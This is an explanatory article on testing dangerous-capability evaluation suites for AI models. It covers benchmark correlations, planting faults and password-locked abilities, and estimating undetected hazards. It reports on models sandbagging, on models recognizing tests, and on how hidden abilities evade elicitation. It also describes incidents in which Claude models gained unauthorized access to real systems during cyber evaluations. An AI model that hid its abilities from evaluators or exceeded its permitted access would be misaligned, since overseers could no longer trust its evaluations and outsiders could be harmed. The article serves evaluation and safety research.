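If one factor explains most benchmark results, a test of dangerous knowledge might measure little besides general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on general benchmarks and calculated the first principal component for each group, which explained just over 70% of the variance. They used each model's position on that component as its capabilities score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark.

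| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| WMDP, chemistry | −0.88 | −0.86 |
| WMDP, cyber | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploits | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| HarmBench, biochemical requests | −0.54 | −0.04 |

The signs are negative because the analysis treats a higher score as safer, and the more capable models were more hazardous. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its results closely follow general ability. The exploit test's results follow it much less. HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Among chat models, which are trained in how to respond to users, compliance was almost unrelated to general ability.

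Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize safety problems with a low correlation, since general progress may solve the others anyway. They also write that tests of dangerous capabilities remain valuable when the correlation is strong, because developers need to know which capabilities emerge as models grow.

A general score could not replace WMDP even at a correlation of 0.87. If the relation is roughly linear, general ability leaves 1 − 0.87², or about 24%, of the variance in WMDP scores unexplained, and a prediction from it would typically be off by about half a standard deviation. An error of that size could easily put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

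The models in that study are now old, but later work on general benchmarks has found a similar pattern. The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model, which gives each AI model a single capability score and places each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but these are partly automatic because the index includes the benchmarks' own scores.

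There is less evidence on hazards themselves. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compares 12 models on hazard-related knowledge and on a defense score for safe responses. The rank correlation was 0.56 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.88), so the two measures could be nearly unrelated or nearly redundant. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures what models are inclined to do rather than what they can do, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

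A strong correlation also depends on how developers have trained models so far, and it may not last. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the dominant component of benchmark scores. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities at once. Both would produce similar scores. The article finds a little evidence for the second explanation in a weaker component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from other models. The Claude models did well at computer tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

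If the second explanation is right, a developer could improve one dangerous ability without improving the others. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind life-science models are an obvious case where predictions based on general ability may be unreliable.

### Structural and predictive tests of a new benchmark

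*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything distinct from eight others, and two standard tests gave different results. The data were the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

The structural test checked whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own, and they did not. One factor dominated, and the second component's variance was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size could produce.

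The predictive test leaves out one benchmark and predicts its scores from the rest. An average of the other scores explained about 77% of the variance in the four professional benchmarks, and a three-factor representation explained about 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. The three-factor representation did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Zhu concludes that a single index misses some structure, but that this structure isn't specific to professional work.

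Passing either test would be encouraging for a proposed ninth evaluation, but one that fails both could still be useful. The structural test requires a pattern that many models share, so a hazard in only one or two models won't create a factor. A new evaluation passes the predictive test when the old ones can predict its scores, which is nearly the opposite of what a suite builder wants. Zhu notes that this test leaves open whether a benchmark adds information that the others lack. The individual prediction errors are more useful here than their average, because a model that scores far above its predicted result may have an ability that the rest of the suite has missed.

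### Ranking models alike and missing the same hazards

Correlation across models shows whether two tests rank models alike, but how much a second test improves detection depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the first. Two tests can rank models alike and still miss different hazards, and an average over many ordinary models can hide this completely.

Suppose two tests, X and Y, each have a threshold of 70. Ninety-nine general-purpose models score between 20 and 60 on both and rank in the same order on each. The hundredth is a narrowly specialized model with a dangerous ability that only Y tests.

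| Models | Score on X | Score on Y | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 general-purpose models | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60, in the same order | Neither test |
| 1 specialized model | 40 | 85 | Y only |

Suppose the specialized model ranks 50th of 100 on X and first on Y. Its two ranks differ by 49, and the 49 models above it on X each drop one place on Y. The squared rank differences sum to 49² + 49, or 2,450, so the rank correlation is 1 − 14,700/999,900, or 0.985. The effective dimensionality of the pair is 1.01. Even if the specialized model ranked last on X and first on Y, the correlation would still be 0.94.

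Sha and Zhao suggest treating a correlation above 0.9 as a sign of redundancy and advise that a new benchmark should have no correlation above 0.7 with existing ones. Their guidelines are meant for general benchmarks, which aim to tell many models apart. Using them here to decide which tests to drop would remove Y and leave the only dangerous model undetected, because the correlation weights all 100 models equally and 99 of them have no hazard to detect.

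A low correlation can mislead in the other direction. If X and Y both test only written answers, they may rank models quite differently and still both miss a model whose dangerous ability is operating laboratory equipment. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation may come from a flawed dataset, such as one with too few questions to pick up small differences.

Scoring rules can create differences between evaluations' results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones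 to some degree. A test with a scoring rule like this might look independent of the rest of a suite without detecting anything new.

### How the choice of models changes the result

Mixing weak and strong models usually makes tests look more alike than they are. Suppose three weak models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 30, 20 and 10 on another, while three strong models score 70, 80 and 90 on the first and 90, 80 and 70 on the second. Within each group, the models' order on one test is reversed on the other, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models it is +0.54, because every strong model outscores every weak one on both tests.

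Real leaderboards have the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In Zhu's study, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor appeared to stand in for model size on an older leaderboard where sizes were public.

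The correlation between two evaluations can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao compared MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with MuSR, a reasoning test. The correlation was about +0.50 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 among 188 models with published scores for each subtask.

Model size explains only part of this. Adjusting for size reduced the correlation on the full leaderboard to +0.32 but barely changed it in the smaller group, where it was −0.63. Sha and Zhao suspect that how the 188 models were selected or trained also contributes. The correlation was positive in all seven other subgroups they checked, so −0.64 is no more the "true" relation than +0.50. Which correlation is relevant to a suite builder depends on which group resembles the models the suite will test.

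Dangerous-capability evaluations usually concern the strongest models, and there is some evidence that tests overlap less among them. Zhang and colleagues found much more overlap between the parts of MMBench, a test of image understanding, among the 50 models that scored lowest on it than among the 50 that scored highest. In a second study, of the Open LLM Leaderboard, effective dimensionality (which is higher when tests overlap less) fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The results differ for weak models, but both suggest that measuring overlap across all models can overstate it for the strongest ones.

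Restricting the comparison to strong models also leaves fewer of them, which makes the correlation less reliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks and at first interpreted it as a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

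### Checking the disagreements before dropping a test

A team that suspects two evaluations of overlapping can work through the following steps.

1. **Choose the models.** Use models near the capability threshold, from several developers, and include any that specialize in the field. Run both tests with the same tools and safeguards.
2. **Calculate the correlation with its interval.** Compare it with the figure for all available models. If the two differ a lot, the overall figure probably reflects general progress.
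3. **Count the verdicts.** Record how often each test puts a model above its threshold when the other does not.
4. **Predict each score from the rest of the suite.** List the models that score much higher than predicted, even if they are still below the threshold.
5. **Read the transcripts for every disagreement.** Look for refusals, scoring errors and differences in what the tasks require.

The third step might produce a table like this for 20 models:

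| | X above threshold | X below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Y above threshold | 6 | 2 |
| Y below threshold | 1 | 11 |

Dropping Y would lose two warnings, and dropping X would lose one. If the transcripts show that the two models that only Y flagged both completed a dangerous task, Y is worth keeping regardless of its correlation with X. If Y's scoring gave them credit for something harmless, the team should fix the scoring and count again.

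A table with no disagreements would be weaker evidence than it looks. If X and Y gave different verdicts on 14% of models, a random sample of 20 models would still show no disagreement about 5% of the time. Even after 99 agreements in a row, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. A team that drops Y on this evidence should therefore record which models it compared, and run Y again on any new model that has specialized training or new tools.

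## Testing the suite with deliberately planted capabilities

Comparing tests with one another can't reveal a hazard that all of them miss. To measure those misses, a team has to know which capabilities the suite should have found, and the most direct way to know is to plant them. Software engineers use the same approach in mutation analysis, planting faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

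### From a planted fault to a new test

After running the suite on every faulty copy of a program, the engineer counts the copies it caught. The engineer then reads the copies that passed every test, works out why the suite missed them, and writes tests that catch them.

A software test suite can miss a planted fault for three reasons, each with a different fix. If no test runs the changed line, the suite needs a new test. If a test runs the line with an input for which the change makes no difference, the suite needs a new input. If the change produces a wrong value that no test checks, the suite needs a stricter check. An AI evaluation can miss a planted ability for matching reasons: no task requires it, the elicitation is too weak, or the scoring gives no credit for it.

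Some survivors are impossible to catch. In the age check from the first section, changing `age >= 18` to `age > 17` gives the same answer for every whole number. Engineers call such a copy an equivalent mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent, and no program can identify them all, so people have to sort some by hand. If a suite catches 14 of 20 planted faults and two of the survivors are equivalent, its real score is 14 of 18, or 78% instead of 70%.

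### The coupling assumption

Most planted faults change a single symbol, while real faults can span many lines. Mutation analysis therefore relies on the coupling assumption, that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

In the age check, tests with the ages 10 and 18 catch all four small faults described earlier. They also catch a bigger mistake, `if 21 <= age < 65`, because an 18-year-old gets the wrong answer. But they miss `if 18 <= age < 65`, which no longer treats people aged 65 and over as adults. No small change to the original line would have prompted the engineer to test an older person, because the line has no upper limit to change.

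*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, states that planted faults are worth catching only if they are coupled to real ones. Most of the real faults in the Java study by Just and colleagues are coupled to planted ones. Inventing more kinds of planted fault may not help much with the rest, since only seven of that study's 357 faults needed a new kind, according to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018).

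Planted faults can be coupled to real ones, meaning that tests that catch the planted faults also catch the real ones, even if the two look different. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), studies agree that coupling exists but disagree about whether real bugs resemble small planted changes. Similarly, a planted AI capability doesn't have to resemble a natural one, as long as the tests that reveal it would also reveal the natural one. There is very little evidence on whether tests for dangerous capabilities meet this condition.

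### Planted faults in teams of AI agents

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied the method to software in which several AI agents divide a job. In one of their ten workflows, an agent receives an airline customer's request and passes it either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. Rules specify which tools each agent may use.

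The researchers defined fourteen kinds of planted change in four families: which agent hands work to which, which tools an agent can use, which tools it must not use, and what its instructions say. This produced 1,873 variants, of which they ran 1,084 after capping the number of each kind. Because a language model can act differently each time, they ran each test three times and used the majority result. The whole study took 29,601 runs.

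They used three definitions of "caught":

- **Changed coordination.** The agents use different tools, hand work to different agents or trigger different restrictions than in the original workflow.
- **Changed outcome.** The agents now fail or refuse a task they used to complete, or the reverse, or they take different steps or take them in a different order.
- **Forbidden call.** An agent successfully uses a tool that the original rules prohibit.

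| Suite | Changed coordination | Changed outcome | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks near the first agent | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two ordinary tasks per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| All tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variants counted | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

The complete suite was certain to get a perfect score, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a variant only if at least one test in that suite caught it. The other rows therefore show shares of the faults the complete suite catches, and nobody knows how many it misses.

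The columns also count different variants, but the results for each kind of change suggest that the fall from 71.7% to 55.9% isn't because the 177 safety-relevant variants are harder to detect. If the quick checks caught those 177 at their average rates for the same kinds of change, they would detect a changed outcome in about 73% of them. They detected a forbidden call in only 56%, so the suite often detected a change without detecting the dangerous act.

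All three smaller suites detected, by a changed outcome, only 19% to 28% of the variants that only removed a restriction. Removing a restriction doesn't break anything, so an agent doing an ordinary task usually carries on as before. Dangerous capabilities similarly add to what a model can do, so a test of ordinary performance gives the model no occasion to use them.

These results come from one agent toolkit and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which is far behind current models. Some of the detections may also be due to chance differences between runs, since taking the majority result of three runs reduces that noise but doesn't eliminate it.

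A team that plants capabilities also has to define what counts as catching one. It could count a capability as caught when any score rises, when a score crosses the capability threshold, or when the model completes the task. Crossing the threshold is usually the right definition, because that changes the verdict. The team should choose the definition before the first run.

### Adding an ability or locking one away

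A team can plant a capability in an AI model in two ways, and they test different parts of a suite.

One way to plant a capability is to train the model on a harmless skill that it lacks, such as repairing errors in an invented laboratory procedure with made-up materials. A biology suite has no questions about invented materials, so the team also has to write versions of its evaluations that use them, keeping the same format, scoring and elicitation. The test shows whether evaluations of this kind can reveal this kind of skill, but it doesn't check the original questions.

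The second method is to lock an ability the model already has, so that it appears only when the prompt contains a password. The team can then run the real suite without the password to test whether the suite's elicitation is strong enough to bring the ability out. This method works for novice-level hazardous abilities that current models already have and that a team could no longer plant as new.

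A password lock also solves the problem of equivalent variants, which have the same capabilities as the original model. If the model succeeds with the password and fails without it, the ability is present and hidden. When testers add a skill by training, they need to check separately that the model learned it. Otherwise, failed training would look like the suite failing to detect the skill.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced these locks in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) because researchers knew of too few natural cases of hidden ability to study them systematically. They locked skills such as programming and mathematics, then tried to recover them by further training without the password. One good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a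 few hundred. When many of the examples were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more didn't bring performance up to the same level. This is a concern for the most advanced hazards, where human experts may not be able to supply good examples.

Later studies show that the result depends on how the model was locked. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models by changing their internal activity. The method failed on a model whose ability had been suppressed differently. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), further training recovered little of the hidden ability in some locked models, unlike in 2024. A suite that recovers abilities hidden in one way may therefore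 miss those hidden in another.

Le and colleagues also found some support for using harmless questions as stand-ins for hazardous ones. When they tuned their method only on school science questions, it recovered withheld answers about hazardous topics too, but this transfer worked only between models with the same kind of lock.

### How often testers find what others have planted

In the most realistic experiments, the testers don't know what is there to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability. One team prepared two models that hid an ability and three harmless decoys with odd habits. A second team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

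After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two that hid an ability and wrongly flagged all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both models that were hiding it, but it sometimes raised the decoys' scores too, so the cause of an increase was hard to identify.

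This confusion matters less for a dangerous-capability suite, because the verdict depends on what the model can do, whether or not it was hiding the ability. A model that improves greatly after one example probably had the ability within easy reach. The decoys are still worth copying, because a proposed test that flags every model with a planted capability is useless if it also flags the models without one.

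Larger collections of models with planted behaviors can show what each extra method contributes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. These are tendencies rather than dangerous abilities, but the design would suit either. An AI investigator questioned each model in 16 runs with each of several tools, making ten guesses per run. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

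One tool shows why an average can mislead someone choosing a ninth test. It gave the investigator transcripts from an automated auditing program, Petri, and the overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But the two approaches found different things:

| Planted behavior | Ordinary conversation | With Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

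If these rates held for every model with the behavior and the runs were independent, two runs of ordinary conversation would miss these two behaviors 27% of the time on average, while one run of each approach would miss them about 15% of the time. A team that judged Petri by its overall rate would have rejected it, although for these two behaviors adding it was better than repeating the default method.

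In the Petri runs, the investigator had both sources of information but still did worse on average, partly because it followed up Petri's suggestions instead of its own ideas. A new evaluation can therefore reduce detection if it takes attention away from the others. Running the new evaluation separately avoids this problem.

### A worked example with 20 planted abilities

Suppose a team plants 20 abilities, each in its own copy of a model, and its eight tests detect 14 of them. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. The team would need roughly 80 planted abilities to narrow that interval to about ten points either side.

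The team then tries two candidates for a ninth test on the six abilities that the first eight tests missed. A simulated laboratory detects four of them, and a new set of multiple-choice questions detects none. If all 20 abilities should count equally, each candidate's marginal detection is the number of abilities it newly detects divided by 20.

| Ninth test | Survivors caught | Total caught | Marginal detection | 95% interval |
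|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated laboratory | 4 of 6 | 18 of 20 | 20 points | 6 to 44 points |
| More multiple-choice questions | 0 of 6 | 14 of 20 | 0 points | 0 to 17 points |

The evidence clearly favors the simulated laboratory, but there is little of it. If the two candidates were equally good, one would still beat the other by four catches to none about one time in eight. The questions might also improve detection in ways that six survivors were too few to show.

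If the team designed the laboratory after studying the six survivors, the laboratory will probably catch those six even if it can't catch anything similar. The team can avoid this by setting aside some planted abilities at the start, hiding them from the test designers, and using only these to measure the gain.

The two abilities the suite still misses deserve as much attention as the score. If both require the model to work for several days, for example, the team has found a specific weakness in the suite that a percentage would not show.

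### Estimating how many real hazards remain

Since the 1970s, engineers have planted faults in programs to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 70% of the planted faults, they have perhaps found 70% of the real ones too.

estimated total = real hazards found / share of planted abilities caught

Suppose the original eight tests have also revealed five real hazards in the model. The estimated total is 5 / 0.70, or about seven, so about two remain undetected.

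That figure depends heavily on the detection rate for real hazards, which nobody has measured:

| Share of real hazards caught | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, the top of the interval | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 70%, the same as for planted abilities | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 46%, the bottom of the interval | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| 35%, if real hazards are half as likely to be caught | 14.3 | 9.3 |

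Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the suite's detection rate for real hazards is exactly 70%, about 15% of the time it would find five or fewer in a model with ten.

The estimate also depends on the mix of hazards. Suppose the suite caught nine of ten planted abilities that involve knowledge but only five of ten that involve long tasks. If one of the five real findings concerned knowledge and four concerned long tasks, estimating each type separately gives 1 / 0.9 + 4 / 0.5, or about nine hazards in total. That leaves about four undetected, about twice as many as the combined detection rate of 14 in 20 would imply.

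The formula is least useful when the suite has found nothing real. Zero divided by any detection rate is zero, so a suite that catches 10% of planted abilities gives the same estimate as one that catches 90%. The team can still calculate how likely the suite would be to find nothing if hazards existed. If there were three independent hazards, a suite with a 70% detection rate would miss all of them about 3% of the time, and one with a 10% rate would miss all of them about 73% of the time. Real hazards may not be independent, though, since a model that recognizes tests could hide all of them at once.

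The estimate also leaves out any kind of hazard the team didn't think to plant. It is best used as a warning when high, and a low figure shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

### Are planted abilities easier or harder to find?

One objection to all of these calculations is that a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. There is evidence for both possibilities.

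Several findings suggest that planted abilities are too easy to uncover. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a behavior that develops gradually would. Some password locks are also crude. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that a wrong password worked as well as the right one with its recovery method.

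But planting can also make an ability unnaturally hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that hid an ability without being directly trained to might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt and resist attempts to draw the ability out.

The method of planting strongly affects the results. Across all of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of planted model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A ninth test could therefore look valuable or useless depending on how the team made its models.

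In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection varied between models only because some showed the planted behavior more strongly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and closely matched the strength of each habit across methods. Tools that examine a model's internal activity still succeeded far more often on some versions than on others. They often did worse on the versions with the most realistic training.

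In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a partly opposite pattern in the same collection, where one tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. Realism can mean natural training or natural behavior, and the two may affect detection differently. They recommend checking that the planted behavior is present, that the model's general abilities are intact, and that its writing and internal activity still look normal. The check on general abilities is essential for capability evaluations, because a model damaged by training may fail a test when it can no longer follow instructions, and the team would wrongly record a miss.

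Since the direction of the error is unknown, a team can't correct for it with a simple adjustment, but it can plant each ability by at least two methods and report the results separately. If the simulated laboratory detects more of the planted abilities than the multiple-choice questions do under every method, the team can trust that ranking more than the detection rates themselves.

A suite's failure to detect a planted capability is firmer evidence about the suite than a successful detection. If the team has confirmed that the capability is present and the suite doesn't reveal it, the suite has a gap, no matter how artificial the capability is. Detecting it shows only that the suite can find that capability in that form.

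### Aiming at what the suite misses

Because misses are informative, a team can look for abilities that its suite will miss instead of planting a representative sample. Kiele and colleagues tested this approach on software. They gave AI models 542 small programming problems, each with a correct solution and a few tests, and asked for a faulty version that would pass those tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the fault was real.

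| Method | First set of problems | Second set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI model, shown the tests | 88% | 79% |
| Same model, not shown the tests | 12% | 23% |
| Conventional tool that makes fixed kinds of change | 4% | 6% |

The percentages are the share of planted faults that the original tests missed and the larger set caught. Results varied by model, and the weakest of the five reached only 32% on the first set when it was shown the tests. Feedback partly made up for not having the tests. When the best model was given up to three attempts and told why each one failed, its success rate without the tests rose from 12% to 84%.

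The best model also produced 65 versions that were intended to be faulty but passed the larger set of tests. One researcher read them all and judged that 49 contained real faults, nine were equivalent to the original program, and seven depended on an ambiguity in the problem. The targeted faults therefore exposed gaps even in the tests meant to check them, although a second reader might have classified some versions differently.

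An AI evaluation team could do the same with its own suite. If every biology test asks for a written answer, the team could plant a harmless skill that appears only when the model operates laboratory software. If every task ends within an hour, it could plant one that takes a day to demonstrate. A team can plant only a few skills, so it needs to choose them carefully, and the empty cells of a coverage matrix are a natural place to start. Each planted skill that the suite misses gives the team a concrete specification for the next test.

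Planted abilities aimed at the suite's weaknesses can't be used to estimate how many hazards remain, because the team chose them for being hard to catch. If the team added ten of them to the 20 in the worked example and the suite missed all ten, the detection rate would fall from 70% to 47%, although the suite hadn't changed. The team should measure detection with one collection, chosen without reference to the existing tests, and decide what to build next with another, aimed at those tests' weaknesses.

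## Finding causes of failure that all the tests share

A shared cause of failure is a single condition that makes many or all of the evaluations in a suite miss at once. Unlike a blind spot, which belongs to one kind of test, it affects tests of different kinds. Suppose every planted ability that a suite misses takes several days to demonstrate, and every test stops the model after an hour. Another test with the same time limit would miss the same abilities, even if it differed from the others in subject, format and difficulty.

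### The common-cause model

Reliability engineers face this problem with backup equipment. A plant with ten cooling pumps can survive the breakdown of any one of them, but a power cut stops all ten. The common-cause model adds such an event to the usual calculation. If b is the chance that a shared cause is present, m is the chance that one test misses a hazard when the cause is absent, and k is the number of tests:

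total miss rate = b + (1 − b) × mᵏ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause makes every test miss the hazard. The second is the chance that the cause is absent and all k tests miss anyway. The table uses b = 0.1 and m = 0.4, so a single test misses 46% of the time. The last column shows the chance that all k tests would miss if they each missed at that rate and were independent.

| Number of tests | Total miss rate | Forecast assuming independence |
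|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.04% |

The second five tests lower the miss rate by less than one percentage point. With only two tests, the two columns are so close that a team would hardly notice the shared cause. If the model had a 50% chance of having the hazard before testing, it still has a 9% chance after ten tests fail to detect it, compared with 0.04% under the independence forecast.

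In this model, adding a ninth test of the same kind lowers the miss rate by about 0.04 percentage points, while halving b lowers it by five points. Adding a test that misses the hazard 80% of the time, but that the shared cause doesn't affect, lowers it by two points, more than fifty times as much as the ordinary ninth test.

b may combine several smaller causes. Five independent causes, each with a 2% chance, give a total of 9.6%, and repairing one leaves 7.8%. A team can roughly estimate b from the share of planted abilities that every test misses, which was 6 of 20 in the earlier example. This estimate may be too high because it also includes misses from blind spots and bad luck, or too low because a harmless planted skill wouldn't trigger the refusals that a hazardous one would.

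### How to check for a shared cause

To check a suspected cause, a team can change one element that the tests share, rerun a few existing tests on the same model, and see whether the scores move together. The tests should differ in other ways, and the team should run the old and new settings side by side.

Suppose scores on four tests rise by 9 to 15 points after a shared setting is changed, while scores normally vary by about 4 points between identical runs. The old setting was probably lowering all four scores, and perhaps scores in the rest of the suite too. If only one score rises, the problem is probably in that test. The size of the increases matters too, because all four scores would rise by chance one time in 16 even if the change had no effect.

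A score can also rise because the change revealed part of the answer. Running the same comparison on a model that lacks the ability helps rule this out.

If changing an element that the tests share doesn't change the scores, that element may still be causing failures, because a second cause can hide its effect. The updated variant that OpenAI gave SecureBio refused every request about evading DNA screening, so extra computing would not have changed its score. A team should therefore deal with refusals first.

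When many scores move together, repairing the shared element is usually more useful than building another test. The repair improves detection in every test that uses the element, and the team already has the tasks and scoring.

### Small computing budgets

Most evaluations of AI agents limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) the agent may read and write on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested the effect of this limit on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled.

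AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the capability threshold were 20%, every test limited to 2 million tokens could place such a model below it.

A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), explains why a small budget makes different tests miss the same hazards. In cyber and software tasks, the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With less than 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested could complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

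Extra computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A small budget is therefore a likely shared cause of failure in cyber tests and simulated laboratories, but a less likely one in multiple-choice biology.

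Results for agents are also mixed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which tested ten leading models on a broader benchmark, found that longer runs eventually stopped helping. Making several attempts helped less than it could have because the agents had trouble telling which attempt was right. That trouble matters less in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the testers can check every attempt.

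A team can check whether its token budget is too small by rerunning a few of its hardest tasks with five or ten times as many tokens. If scores are still rising at the highest budget, they are lower bounds. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost around $10 each on average, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000, probably much less than a new test that requires unpublished laboratory data.

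AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. It also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that gives an agent tools and tracks its work.

### Shared tools and test environments

A poor scaffold can lower the scores of every test that uses it. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, compared models that answered directly with models that could use tools to examine a fixed collection of material. With tools, accuracy in one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds. Most models also improved when the limit on messages rose from 15 to 30 and then 50, but Claude models gained the most and GPT models leveled off earlier. A shared limit can therefore hold back some models more than others.

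Using one general scaffold for a whole suite is convenient, but it may understate what models can do. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that models performed substantially worse in a single general framework than in setups designed for one field.

Faults in a test environment can spread in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. This shared fault exposed outsiders to harm. A fault that disabled a tool could just as easily make a capable model fail many tests.

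Evaluators can check for a shared cause of failure by rerunning a few tasks in a scaffold that another team built. It also helps to have a person or a simple program attempt each task with only the tools that the model gets. If neither can complete the task, the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Models that recognize tests or underperform

A model that can tell a test from real use might deliberately do worse on every test in the suite. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly make this distinction, though that doesn't show that they usually hide dangerous abilities. If a model did hide them, adding another test it could recognize would not help much.

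Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the more detailed arguments that current models are unlikely to hide what they can do. This argument concerns models that might sabotage an organization from inside, rather than help people make weapons. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's definition, which covers any ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for evaluating and controlling its models.

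The evidence is mostly about what models do badly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic found models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

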